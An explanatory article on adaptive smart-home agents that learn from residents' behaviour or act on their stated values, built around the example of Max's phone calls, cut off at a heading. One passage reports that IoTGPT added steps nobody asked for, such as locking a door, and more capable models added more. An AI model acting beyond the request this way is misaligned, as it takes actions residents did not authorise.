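# Learning what residents do or respecting the values they state: how adaptive smart-home agents handle the conflict

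## What an adaptive home agent does, and how behaviour and values come apart

An adaptive home agent is software that senses a home, controls its devices, and revises its own rules for acting as it gathers evidence about the people it serves. The devices may include heating, lights, door locks, a television or a phone. An ordinary timer also controls a device, but it only repeats the rule someone gave it.

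Part of that evidence is residents' recorded behaviour, including the commands they give, the changes they make to devices by hand and the routines they keep. Residents can also state their values by saying what matters to them (family, pleasure, privacy, saving energy), usually in order of importance. Behaviour and stated values often support the same action. A divergence occurs when they support different actions and the agent cannot follow both, as when it must either let a phone call ring through or send it to voicemail.

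### The agent's cycle

An adaptive home agent repeatedly senses the state of the home, decides what to do, acts on a device, and receives some form of correction from the residents.

Google's Nest Learning Thermostat goes through the whole cycle. According to Google's help page *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the thermostat registers the temperature changes residents make, along with signals from its motion sensor and the location of a resident's phone. It heats or cools to the target temperature that a schedule sets for each part of the day. Residents correct it by changing the temperature by hand. After enough of these changes, the software can update a preset temperature, shift the time of a scheduled change or add a new entry to the schedule.

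Residents choose how much of this happens without their approval. In Automatic mode, the thermostat changes the schedule and sends a notification. In Suggestions mode, it proposes the change, and the resident accepts or rejects it. Google also offers a reset that erases the learned temperature preferences, for households whose routine has changed significantly. According to Google's *Disable learning for the temperature schedule*, the existing schedule stays in force when learning is switched off, and automatic changes that depend on whether anyone is at home have a separate setting.

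*SMASH* (Rahimi, Trentin and colleagues, 2021) describes an experimental agent that acts on a resident's ranked values. In one scenario, a resident called Max asks the system to play a television programme. A smart sofa identifies him by his weight when he sits down, and the programme starts. A few minutes later his boss calls. Max is off duty and ranks pleasure above work obligations, so the system sends the call to voicemail. Then his mother calls. Max ranks family above pleasure, so the system mutes the television and lets the phone ring. When he leaves the sofa to talk, the system records the programme, and it resumes playing when he sits down again.

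Max doesn't correct anything in this scenario, though he easily could, for instance by calling his boss back immediately. That would be an override, which is when a resident manually reverses or corrects something the agent did. Overrides are the clearest corrections a home agent gets, but even they are ambiguous. A resident who turns up the heating at nine in the evening may think the schedule is wrong, or may just have a cold that night. It is even harder to interpret the lack of an override, because a resident who leaves a setting alone may approve of it, may not have noticed it, or may not think it worth getting up to change.

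### Reward, Q-values and the Q-learning update

One common way to turn a correction into a changed rule is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that it learns to maximise over time. The designer decides what earns a reward and how large it is.

Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell holds a Q-value, the agent's running estimate of the total future reward from taking that action in that situation. Rahimi, Trentin and colleagues (2021), in *Q-SMASH*, a follow-up that adds learning from behaviour to the value-based agent, chose the method because it needs no prior model of how the environment will respond. This suits a home, where the agent has information about only part of what goes on. After every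 action the agent revises one cell:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a the action taken, r the reward received and s′ the next situation. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the difference between a new estimate (the reward just received plus the best the agent expects from there on) and the old one. The agent moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one.

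The learning rate α, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, sets how far each update moves a Q-value. For example, if the boss calls while Max is off duty, and the agent has a Q-value of 0.5 for voicemail and 0 for letting the phone ring, it picks voicemail. Max calls back immediately, which counts as an override, and the designer has set the reward for an override at −1. If the expected future reward is 0 and α is 0.1, the value of voicemail falls to 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.5) = 0.35. Three more overrides lower it to 0.22, 0.09 and then −0.02, which is below the value of ringing, so the agent changes its rule. With α at 0.5, a single override would have been enough. A high learning rate therefore helps an agent adapt quickly to a new habit, but also makes it more likely to change its rule because of one unusual evening.

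The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35 per cent of the weight of an immediate one (0.9¹⁰). At 0, only the immediate reward counts, so a thermostat would never learn to heat the house at six for a resident who gets up at seven, because at six the energy costs money and nobody is awake to benefit from the warmth.

The Q-learning formula doesn't specify where the reward r comes from, so the designer chooses between behaviour and stated values when defining it, before the agent has learned anything. In the example, r came from overrides, so the agent learned to follow behaviour. If the designer instead gave +1 whenever an action agreed with Max's stated ranking, the agent would settle on voicemail under the same update, however often he called back.

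### Preferences, revealed preferences and values

A preference ranks one option above another. For example, Max prefers answering a call to missing it, or 20 degrees to 18. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chose, not from what they said. If Max picks up the phone when he could have let it ring out, an observer may infer that he prefers answering. This inference requires that Max had both options, knew he had them and did not choose by mistake, none of which a log of answered calls records.

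Values are broader than preferences. *SMASH*, by Rahimi and colleagues, describes values as the criteria by which people select and justify actions and judge other people and events. One value can support many preferences. For example, someone who cares about saving energy may prefer a cooler bedroom, shorter showers and a television that switches itself off. Only some of what a resident tells a home agent is a stated value. "Lock the doors at ten" is an instruction, "I work from the office on Tuesdays" is a fact, and "I like it at 20 degrees" is a preference. "My family comes before my own comfort" states a value and ranks it above comfort.

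*SMASH* takes its vocabulary of values from the theory of basic human values, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz first published in 1992 and later refined. The refined version arranges 19 values in a circle according to how well people can pursue them together. Actions in pursuit of one value usually serve its neighbours as well, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Rahimi and colleagues cite cross-national tests in support of this arrangement. Their scenario uses only three of the 19 values: Benevolence-Caring for Max's family relations, Hedonism for his pleasure in watching television, and Conformity-Rules for his obligation to answer a work call.

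The circle describes how values relate in general but doesn't rank them for any particular person, so the agent has to get the value order (the ranking that applies in a given situation) from the resident. Values that are generally compatible can still conflict on a given evening, since one phone call can set almost any two against each other.

Rahimi and colleagues also draw on research that found values are stable over time, and conclude that a resident needs to configure a system's values only once for a long period. The finding doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a man may rank family, pleasure and duty at fifty much as he did at forty and still want his phone to behave differently at eight in the evening after he changes jobs.

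### The boss's call

Suppose Max usually answers when his boss calls in the evening while he is off duty, even though he has told the agent that he ranks leisure above work obligations. *Q-SMASH*, by Rahimi and colleagues, describes a similar case, in which some people's values don't oblige them to take work calls while off duty or on vacation, but they take them most of the time anyway. The paper attributes this to the importance of their responsibilities, and adds that acting out of line with one's values is not necessarily a bad thing in a person's life. That explanation may well be right for many of them, but at least six explanations fit the same log of answered calls.

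Max may be showing weakness of will, which is what philosophers call acting against one's own judgement. When the phone rings, he believes it would be better not to answer, but he answers out of habit or nerves and is annoyed with himself afterwards. In that case, his ranking is accurate and his behaviour is a mistake by his own standards.

Max may instead be making a justified exception. He puts leisure first on an ordinary evening, but tonight a colleague is ill or a delivery has gone missing, and he would defend his decision. This is probably the closest of the six to what Rahimi and colleagues have in mind. It fits the word "usually" if his boss calls only in emergencies. Otherwise, an exception that occurs on most evenings begins to look like a rule.

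Or Max may have changed his mind. He ranked leisure first when he set up the system, was promoted six months later, found that he liked the work, and never went back to the settings.

Outside pressure would not change how Max ranks leisure and work. If he answers calls because he fears for his job, he reveals a preference for answering over risking his position, which is a different comparison from the one he made when he stated his values. He might let every call go to voicemail if his boss had no power over him.

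The system may also have captured Max's values incorrectly. In the *SMASH* scenario, the designers classed a work call under Conformity-Rules, a label Max might not accept. If he answers because he does not want to leave his colleagues in difficulty, his motive is closer to caring than to obedience, and he never ranked leisure above caring. His behaviour would then match his values but not the system's representation of them.

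Finally, someone other than Max may answer. If his partner picks up his phone, or a child takes the call on a shared device, the agent still records the call as answered by Max.

More than one of these explanations can be true, on different evenings or on the same one, and they call for different responses. If Max is weak-willed, sending the call to voicemail may help him, but if he is under pressure, he could lose his job over it. If he has changed his mind, the agent needs a new ranking, and if he stated his value badly, it needs to ask a better question. Calls that somebody else answered should not be in his record. Recording another hundred answered calls would make the agent more certain that the next one will be answered, but it could not infer why without further information.

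### What Alexa+ and Gemini for Home do in late 2026

Two commercial assistants that now offer control of the home, Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home, rely on large language models, which can interpret free-form requests. Amazon launched Alexa+ in 2025, and it is free to Prime subscribers, according to Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*. Amazon (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of customers use its new Alexa experiences, and it has built a hub for lights, locks and thermostats into its latest Echo Dot speaker. Gemini for Home entered early access in October 2025 and has replaced Google Assistant on Google's speakers, displays, cameras and doorbells, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*. The voice assistant was still in early access in late November 2026, according to the news site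 Infobae.

Both companies let users set up routines by describing them. Amazon (2025) lists creating routines by voice as a function of Alexa+. BGR's *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On* gives the example of someone who locks the front door, turns off the living-room lights and lowers the thermostat to 68 degrees Fahrenheit around ten every night. The user tells Alexa+ about this habit, which a learning agent would instead pick up by observation, and Alexa+ takes over the tasks.

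Google's help page for its "Help me create" feature describes how Gemini turns a request into an automation with starters (what sets it off), actions and optional conditions. The user can edit the automation before saving it. Some of the sample requests are close to stated values, such as "Save energy while I'm away." Once saved, though, the automation is a fixed rule about particular devices, and the value behind it has no further effect. Users can also have a routine start when a camera detects an event they have described. Kerns (2026), in *Google Home throws smart home newbies a bone with 'suggested automations'*, describes the suggestions Google added in July 2026 as ready-made routines, such as switching on outdoor lights and security cameras around sunset, so they are apparently not learned from residents' habits.

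Other actions are based on statements the agent has saved. Google's help page *Learn more about Ask Home*, which covers the chat function of the Google Home app, gives the example of a user who has saved blue as a favourite colour and can ask for the living-room lights in "my favorite color." After the initial set-up, Ask Home saves only what the user explicitly asks it to save or confirms. Users can also state preferences for the Home Brief, a daily summary of camera events, such as leaving out vehicles. These preferences affect only the summary and don't control any device. According to Android Authority, Gemini has also been able since May 2026 to use saved details, such as a nanny's name, when it answers questions about camera history on speakers and displays.

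Alexa+ stores notes on request and asks questions to learn a user's preferences. According to Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+*, it can remember which of two songs with the same title the user meant after one correction. Whatever the mechanism, this has the same effect as a learning rate close to 1. Engadget reports that some users find its memory less dependable. Anyone who uses a supported device on the account can also access the notes, according to Amazon's *About Remember This with Alexa+*, so the problem of the other person on Max's phone arises for statements as well as for behaviour.

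Learned patterns play a larger part in Amazon's account of its assistant than in Google's. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, claims that Alexa+ can learn a home's patterns and, for example, start a morning routine when it recognises a particular person. Business Today's *Amazon Alexa+ launches in India with AI powered features* also describes reminders and warnings of schedule clashes based on a user's routines. Amazon's help pages give more detail about an older feature, Hunches, but do not specify whether it works the same way under Alexa+. Hunches are on by default, but Alexa acts on one without asking only if the user has made it an automatic action, according to Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*. Amazon's *Control Your Home Temperature with Alexa Hunches* explains that a user can, for example, allow Alexa to change the temperature when it has a hunch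 that everyone is asleep or out. According to Amazon's *What Is Alexa Automatic Grouping?*, Alexa groups devices by default, without needing such permission, based on their names or on how residents typically use them together.

Google's clearest example of learning from behaviour is the Nest thermostat's Smart Schedule, which is separate from Gemini's conversational functions. Its Suggestions mode shows the resident a learned pattern for approval, which gives Max's thermostat a check that his call log lacks.

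Neither company's help pages for these features describe a ranking of a resident's values. The assistants mostly store facts, preferences and instructions. Amazon's technical account of the 2025 launch comes closest to addressing what happens when behaviour and stated values diverge. It describes personalisation as both implicit and explicit, with Alexa+ matching common patterns, occasionally asking users to confirm a preference, and recalling specific facts they asked it to remember. It does not specify which takes precedence when a pattern and a remembered statement conflict.

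## The case for following what residents do

Amazon's account does not specify whether a pattern or a remembered statement takes precedence. One option is for the agent to always follow the pattern. It then treats what residents do as its evidence of what they want, and changes its rules when their behavior changes.

The practical argument for following what residents do is that a device needs a specific setting, and a stated value rarely provides one. "Saving energy matters to me" doesn't determine whether a thermostat should hold 18 degrees or 19. A resident who turns the dial to 19 at seven on a frosty morning provides the temperature, the time and the weather conditions with no extra effort. People also struggle to translate a wish into settings. In *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked participants to prepare a house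 for watching a film. One didn't know how to make it feel like a cinema, and another said they would have to think hard to explain what that meant.

Manually written rules also go out of date. *Managing Adaptive Versatile Environments* (Youngblood, Cook and Holder) describes this as the programming problem of home automation, because someone has to write the rules and then rewrite them whenever the residents' way of life changes. An agent that keeps observing the residents can pick up the change without anyone editing its settings.

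Behavioural data is also plentiful, though less so than the raw counts suggest. In MavPad, a student apartment that Youngblood's team fitted with sensors, the system recorded an average of 10,310 motion and lighting events a day, of which only 18 were uses of a light. The rest show where the resident was and when, which helps the agent recognise a situation, but they aren't choices about the lighting.

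All of this supports using behaviour to predict what residents will do. Acting on the prediction also requires assuming that if a user performs an action in a given context, it is the correct action whenever a similar context occurs. Guivarch, Camps and colleagues (2014) state this assumption openly in *Self-adaptation of a learnt behaviour*. Philosophers who defend revealed preference argue for something like it in general. The engineers mostly take it as a working rule, which is reasonable for controlling a reading lamp.

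### Putting comfort and energy on one scale

Copying residents exactly would also copy their waste, such as lights they leave on in empty rooms. Michael Mozer's Neural Network House, a project of the 1990s and early 2000s at the University of Colorado at Boulder, therefore combined learning from residents with a goal of conserving energy. According to Youngblood and colleagues, the system used 75 sensors to run the furnace, space heaters, water heater, lights and ceiling fans of a real home, and its control policy considered both comfort and energy use. A neural network predicted which zones of the house people would occupy, and another component estimated the natural light in each zone. Several Q-learning controllers then chose the settings in response to events in the house rather than at fixed time intervals, which kept the learning problem manageable.

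To trade comfort against energy, an agent needs both in the same unit. A designer can write a simple cost of this general kind as:

cost = energy used × price + λ × discomfort

The reward is the negative of the cost, and λ sets the monetary value of one unit of discomfort. Suppose the designer counts each override as one unit and sets λ at 5 cents, and that dimming a hall light saves 0.2 cents an hour. Dimming then increases the reward as long as the resident overrides it less than once per 25 hours of dimmed light. With λ at 1 cent, the threshold is once per five hours.

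An override shows that the resident minded the dim light, but not how many cents they would pay to avoid it. Someone has to choose λ, which sets how much comfort the household should give up to save energy. So even an agent that learns only from behaviour depends on someone's judgement about values.

Mozer's system also experimented on its residents by occasionally changing its policy to use less energy and keeping the change unless they overrode it. This is an efficient way to learn how little light people will tolerate, provided that they approve of the changes they don't override. Youngblood and colleagues describe the design but give no figures for comfort or energy use.

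### Learning a routine

MavHome, the University of Texas at Arlington project that included MavPad, aimed to predict a resident's next action and perform it first. Its designers assumed that people follow routines, which show up as recurring sequences of events. The approach is difficult because a home can be in so many situations. Fifteen devices and sensors with two states each have 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations. At a hundredth of a second for each, an agent would need about five and a half minutes to consider them all, and the project's real environments had closer to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations.

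MavHome avoids most of these combinations by looking for episodes, which are groups of events that recur close together in time. It first observes the resident without automating anything. A data-mining program then searches the record for frequent or regular episodes and turns each into a Markov chain, a series of events in which each event affects which others are likely to follow. Related episodes, such as watching television and reading in the same room, form larger groups. Once the system is running, an algorithm derived from data compression estimates the next event, and another component estimates which episode the resident is in. If the evidence is strong enough, the agent looks ahead in the chain and carries out the next step itself.

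Grouping the episodes made a large difference in tests. Youngblood and colleagues simulated a typical week in MavLab, their own workplace. Their virtual inhabitant, based on recorded data, used the lights about 25 times a day. Acting on predictions of the next event alone removed 9.7 per cent of these interactions. A model of the episodes without the groups removed 38.3 per cent, and the full system removed 76 per cent. On a simulated typical day in MavPad, based on data from a real resident, prediction alone reduced the uses of a light from 18 to 17, and the full system reduced them to 5.

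These results show that lighting habits are regular enough to automate, but both tests ran in a simulator and repeated a typical period after training on real data. The predictor reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on test data from the recorded set, but only 24 to 60 per cent on the stream of events in the MavLab simulation. The team also automated a second MavPad resident's apartment for two weeks, using an early version that couldn't adapt, but reports no result. Its paper is an unfinished draft in which the test with a third resident is only a heading.

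*An Intelligent Fuzzy Agent Approach for Realising Ambient Intelligence* (Doctor, Hagras and Callaghan, 2005) describes an agent that controlled a real person's surroundings in the Essex iDorm, a student bedroom full of concealed sensors. One user stayed there for five consecutive days. For the first three, the agent only monitored the user. Each time the user changed a device, the agent recorded the current state of seven inputs (indoor and outdoor light and temperature, pressure on the chair and the bed, and the time) and ten outputs, including lamps, blinds, a heater and a media player.

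The agent turned these snapshots into fuzzy rules, whose conditions can hold to a degree between 0 and 1. A room at 17 degrees might count as "cold" to degree 0.7 and "normal" to degree 0.2, so a small change in temperature doesn't flip the agent abruptly from one rule to another. Each snapshot first produces its own rule, of the form "if it is dark outside and someone is on the bed, set the bedside lamp to this level." Snapshots with the same conditions often contain different settings, and the agent merges them by taking a weighted average:

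merged setting = Σ (w × y) / Σ w

Here y is the setting the user chose in one snapshot, and w is how well that snapshot fits the rule's conditions. If the user once set the lamp to 80 per cent with a fit of 0.9, and once to 40 per cent with a fit of 0.3, the merged setting is (72 + 12) / 1.2, or 70 per cent. The agent then gives the rule the fuzzy lamp level that best matches that number. Averaging is a sensible way to handle a person's inconsistent lamp settings. But a phone call either rings or goes to voicemail, so averaging those choices would amount to a weighted vote among past evenings.

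The agent learned 186 rules from three days of observation. It then controlled the room for two days, during which the user could override it, and added another 120. Rule changes caused by the user's overrides levelled off by early afternoon on the second day. Youngblood and colleagues report that an earlier iDorm agent ran in a 132-hour experiment. Doctor and colleagues treat a falling number of overrides as a sign of satisfaction. This is plausible, but the only user may also have got used to the room over the two days.

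### Correcting what the agent has learned

An agent that follows behaviour has to detect when the behaviour changes. In the iDorm, the agent carried out each override at once and rewrote the outcome of every rule that had contributed to the rejected action. Doctor and colleagues saw that this could make it overreact to a single odd evening, and suggested adding "learning inertia". The agent would wait until the user had made the same change several times before altering a rule, and would keep the old rule in case the old habit returned.

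Before an agent can learn from overrides, it has to distinguish them from ordinary actions. Amadeus, a system developed in Toulouse, addresses this problem. A resident who switches off a lamp may be objecting to what the agent did or may just be finished with the lamp for the evening. Amadeus has no button for reporting mistakes and doesn't ask residents questions, so it has to infer when they are objecting.

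The system stores each learned action with the situation in which the user performed it, described as a range of acceptable values for every sensor, for example a light level between 0 and 30 with someone in the room. When all the values fall within their ranges, the stored rule becomes valid and its action becomes a candidate. Before the system acts, it records which rules are valid. It counts the user's next action as a contradiction if that action puts things back as they were, meaning that the same rules are valid as before the system acted, and if nobody and nothing else has operated the same device in between.

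Amadeus, the system built by Guivarch and colleagues, then revises as little as possible. It first tries to narrow one of the ranges of the rule that proposed the action. If the user switched the lamp off at a light level of 28, the upper limit of 30 can move down until it excludes 28, though a single contradiction may move it only part of the way. If narrowing a range cannot exclude the situation, Amadeus lowers the rule's estimated gain, a number for how worthwhile its action is compared with those of other rules. The gain drops below that of every other rule that was valid at the time, so Amadeus chooses one of those rules next time. This can upset the order among other rules, which then adjust their own gains step by step. If two rankings conflict, Amadeus keeps the newer one.

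The researchers tested this in 20 simulated runs of 50 days each, with a virtual user, a light and an electric shutter. The user operated the devices about 79 times a day without Amadeus. With it, he did so 12.8 times on the first day and 0.9 times a day between days 11 and 25. After the researchers slightly changed his taste in lighting, he operated the devices 1.8 times a day on average for ten days, and 0.6 times a day after that. In a harsher version, he suddenly wanted to live in the dark. He operated the devices 7.1 times on the first day after that change, but only 0.4 times a day over the last 15 days.

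Amadeus recovers quickly when the user changes his mind, without starting over. But the virtual user is designed to act on his preferences. He never operates the shutter out of habit and then regrets it, so the experiment could not have revealed a difference between imitating his actions and satisfying his preferences.

### From device settings to preferences

The older systems tie what they learn to particular devices, so when a resident replaces an air conditioner with a fan, the agent loses everything it knew about cooling. IoTGPT, the agent that Yu and colleagues tested, uses a large language model to extract a more general preference from the same record.

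Given the request "make the bedroom ready for sleep," IoTGPT first breaks the task into subtasks, such as adjusting the air conditioner and dimming a lamp. It then writes the device commands for each one, leaving blanks where the user has not specified a value. It fills the blanks from a table of preferences that the model has inferred from past use of the devices. The table covers six properties of the home: temperature, brightness, humidity, noise, air quality and security. Each context has its own table, since someone may want a cooler room for exercise than for sleep. If the table shows that the user likes it cool at night, IoTGPT can therefore set the speed of a fan it has never controlled before. The user can review the whole plan before it takes effect, and any correction goes into memory.

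Fifteen people aged 24 to 32 compared IoTGPT with two earlier language-model agents, Sasha and SAGE, on eight requests. They rated how well the settings matched a set of preferences, giving IoTGPT an average of 6.02 out of 7, SAGE 3.04 and Sasha 2.20. After the researchers swapped some of the devices, the scores were 5.57, 3.18 and 1.93, so IoTGPT kept most of its lead. However, the preferences were not the participants' own. Collecting each person's history would have taken too long, so the researchers had GPT-4o generate 100 random interactions and explained the resulting tables to the participants. The ratings therefore show that IoTGPT can apply a given set of preferences, but not whether it can learn a real person's.

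The same participants also set up three automations, the hardest involving six or more devices. They rated IoTGPT as less work and easier to use than Samsung's SmartThings app, in which they had to specify each action by hand. IoTGPT finished about 69 to 76 per cent faster when its memory already held earlier tasks than when its memory started empty. Participants used the systems for about an hour, which is too short for a habit to form or change.

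In a separate test on 97 requests, IoTGPT with an empty memory produced all the required commands for up to 83.51 per cent of them, depending on the language model. Some of its additional commands were harder to score. For example, when told to save energy if nobody was home, it also locked the door. Many residents would welcome that, but the request didn't mention it. More capable models tended to add more such steps.

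HomeLLaMA, the assistant described in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), keeps the learning inside the home. It uses a model small enough for a household computer, trained on about 14,000 commands that GPT-4 had matched to relevant devices. The user can accept, advise on or reject each plan the model proposes. If the user rejects a plan, the assistant asks permission to consult a larger model online, and if the user agrees, it hides the real command among invented ones. After each conversation, the small model writes a short profile containing the topic, the preference, the command and the plan the user finally accepted. If someone says "I am thirsty" and accepts a latte, the profile records both. The model merges similar profiles and consults the three closest to each new command.

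Huang and colleagues tested HomeLLaMA's choice of devices on 100 commands for which people had listed the relevant devices. The score is the number of correct devices in an answer minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number in the answer. HomeLLaMA scored 0.51 to 0.55, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed, which was higher than two other local systems but lower than the cloud-based ones. The formula doesn't penalise omissions, so an answer that names one correct lamp but omits the blinds and the television still scores a perfect 1.

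In an online survey of 100 people, HomeLLaMA received the highest ratings for personalisation, about 4.35 out of 5, but respondents were judging plans based on feedback the researchers had supplied. Ten people also used the assistant on a laboratory computer over 25 days and 50 exchanges, averaging 45.6 minutes of actual use each. Their ratings for personalisation and ease of use rose steadily, and by the end they hardly ever turned to the online model. This is consistent with the assistant learning, but people also get better at phrasing requests after making 50 of them, and this part of the study had no other system for comparison.

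Both agents learn partly from what users say through commands, corrections and accepted plans. They can learn more from these than Amadeus can infer from the absence of a contradiction, since a person who accepts a plan has at least had the chance to look at it. But the profiles don't rank preferences by importance. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who likes a room both cool and quiet. IoTGPT turns on the air conditioner because it doesn't represent the noise as a side effect, and the researchers acknowledge that this is the wrong choice for someone who cares more about quiet.

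### The boss's call as behaviour

Max ranks leisure above work obligations, yet he usually answers when his boss calls in the evening. MavHome's method would find an episode in which the boss calls and Max picks up. The iDorm's method would give "ring" most of the weighted votes. Under Amadeus's assumptions, an answered call counts as a success if nobody contradicts it. Each method would learn to let the phone ring, which would be right if Max is making justified exceptions or has changed his mind about work.

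Suppose two men have identical records. Both answer their boss, but one is content and the other spends the rest of the evening wishing he hadn't. If the reward comes from overrides and neither man overrides anything, a Q-learning agent receives the same entries for both and learns the same Q-values. It has no variable that could represent the second man's regret.

Learning inertia doesn't solve this either. It keeps rare actions from changing a rule, so one emergency at the office wouldn't change the agent's policy. But a habit that Max regrets every time could still change it, because he repeats the habit. The language-model agents let him object to a plan, but they present it when he makes a request, and he may not regret the call until the next morning.

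Amadeus would have trouble detecting even a plain mistake if the resident could not undo it. The system detects a contradiction when a resident reverses its action, such as an unwanted change to a lamp. But if it wrongly sends a call from the boss to voicemail, Max cannot make that call ring again. He can only call back, which creates a new situation that the system would probably not link to its error.

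A defender of following behaviour can reply that regret strong enough to matter will eventually change what a resident does. If Max is unhappy enough, he will start silencing his phone at eight, and the agent will learn that too. This reply is good where acting on the regret is easy and safe, as with most lights and thermostats. It is weaker for someone who is afraid of his boss, or who reaches for a ringing phone before thinking.

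MavHome offers Max another option. Before carrying out any action, it checks a list of rules about safety and the resident's standing wishes. Youngblood and colleagues give the example of never turning off a night light. The system blocks any action that breaks a rule and reports the violation to its learning component. When a learned pattern conflicts with a stated wish, the system follows the wish, although it is otherwise designed to predict behaviour. Max could use such a rule to send all work calls to voicemail after eight, but he would have to write it himself, because the rule checker works with instructions about particular actions and cannot derive one from "leisure comes before work."

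## Acting on the values residents state

To apply "leisure comes before work" when the boss calls, an agent needs data on which actions serve leisure and which serve work, and a way to choose when it can't serve both. Value-based agents store a list of the resident's values, usually in order of importance, and a record of how each action affects those values. Max then only has to state his ranking, rather than write a separate rule for every device.

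### Why start from values

One argument for this approach is that values change more slowly than habits. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) cites research suggesting that people share a common set of values, differ mainly in how they rank them, and keep that ranking fairly stable over their lives. If Max moves to a night shift, most of what an agent has learned about his evenings becomes useless within a day, but he probably still puts his family above television.

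Even when a resident's ranking of values stays the same, what those values mean can change. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) treats values as abstract concepts that people interpret differently depending on the context and the time. In a mutual-aid community, fairness might mean that nobody asks for more help than they give. In a community whose volunteers support older people, who mostly ask for help rather than give it, fairness would mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Similarly, "family first" could mean letting every call ring when Max's mother is ill, and keeping the phone silent when there is a newborn in the house.

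Values also apply to new situations, which is probably the best argument for using them. The first time a child's school calls, an agent that learns from behaviour has no record of what Max does, but one that has his ranking of values can compare the options. Cranefield and colleagues give the example of a man who is trying to lose weight but eats cake on his birthday. His concern for health can still favour walking to the shop over driving, although eating and transport have no routine in common. However, the agent needs to know how each new action affects health or family, and this information is hard to supply.

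Finally, an action chosen for a value is easy to explain. "Your mother's call rang because you put family above pleasure" is short, and Max can disagree with it. With a Q-learning agent, the only explanation would be that one number had risen above another. Cranefield and colleagues argue that people who know which values an agent acts on can predict what it will do, and will trust it more. They don't test this claim, because they leave the mechanism for producing these explanations to future work.

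A stated ranking can also let an agent tell apart the two men with identical call records, which a Q-learning agent couldn't do, as long as the man who regrets answering has told the agent that he ranks leisure first.

### Choosing a meal by unmet values

Cranefield and colleagues add values to a belief-desire-intention agent, a common design in which a program keeps track of its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to. In their example, a care robot has to provide a meal for its user. It can make toast, heat a frozen meal, or get pizza from a local company or a cheaper, less sustainable multinational.

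The robot considers four values: the user's desires, health, wealth and sustainability. Each value v has a target T(v) and a current level S(v), which falls over time if nothing is done to serve it. Each plan has annotations for how much it raises or lowers each level. For example, choosing pizza raises desire by 20. The robot picks the plan that minimises this sum over all the values:

Σ sal(v) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

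Here S(v) is the value's level after the plan, and sal(v) is its salience, or how much it matters for the current goal. Squaring makes one large shortfall count more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. A shortfall of 40 adds 1,600 to the sum, while four of 10 add 400. A value above its target adds nothing, so a user who has had plenty of treats lately gains nothing from another pizza.

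In the paper's main example, all targets are 100, all saliences are equal, and the levels start at 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. With saliences of 1, the formula gives these totals:

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
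| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Multinational pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal has the lowest sum, but Cranefield and colleagues report that their program chose the local pizza. The pizza is worse than the frozen meal for health, wealth and sustainability, and better only for desire, which is already above target. No change to the saliences could give the pizza the lower sum, so the program must have used a different formula or different numbers from the ones in the paper. This weakens the argument about explanation, though it doesn't invalidate the method. A user told that the robot had ordered pizza because of his values could not easily have noticed the error.

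The program chose in less than a quarter of a second. Its designers set the annotations by hand. They also required that values which usually conflict not both be important at the same time, which would exclude some of the conflicts a home agent most needs to resolve.

*Towards natural interaction with smart homes* (Benzi, Fogli and Guida, 2017) proposes a similar agent, called HOME, for a whole house. HOME is also a belief-desire-intention agent, and its decisions depend on values such as health, comfort and security, which the researchers describe as "abstract and permanent needs". It reaches decisions through dialogue with the inhabitants, using the same concepts of values, beliefs, desires and intentions. This gives residents a chance to object before the agent acts, which would work well for planning next week's heating, but there is little time for discussion when a phone is already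 ringing.

### SMASH, layer by layer

SMASH, the agent that serves Max, applies stated values to ordinary household devices. It was the subject of a doctoral project begun in 2018, with supervisors from Mines Saint-Étienne and the telecoms company Orange. *Human-centered Adaptation of Smart Environments* (2021), the resulting thesis, criticises common agent designs in its abstract for reasoning about goals, plans and actions without giving a central place to people's subjective concerns. SMASH therefore uses the resident's values in each of its four layers.

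The value-reasoning layer starts with a default order of values, which can leave out any the resident considers unimportant. Rules then adjust this order to the situation by moving a value to the top or bottom, placing it above, below or level with another, or deleting it. For example, a rule could put pleasure above work obligations whenever Max is off duty. The result can depend on the sequence in which the rules run. If one rule moves pleasure to the top and the next places family above pleasure, family ends up first, but reversing the two rules would put pleasure first.

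The goal-reasoning layer selects the agent's goals. Some goals come directly from the resident, and the agent activates others itself. When Max asks for the channel Canal+ while the television is off, an activation rule adds the goal of turning the television on. Goal-impact rules then rate a goal's effect on a value as positive, neutral or negative in the current context. The layer deletes goals that have a negative effect on a value in the current list and sorts the rest by the importance of the values they affect.

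For each goal, the planning layer uses Fast Downward, an existing program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the home's current state to the desired one. Each action is defined by the conditions it requires and the effects it has. Before the search begins, SMASH removes every action that has a negative effect on a listed value. If the planner finds no sequence using the remaining actions, the goal fails.

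The acting layer breaks each action into commands for particular devices. Another set of rules scores how these commands affect the resident's values, and the action scores in the planning layer are derived from those command scores.

### Max's two phone calls, rule by rule

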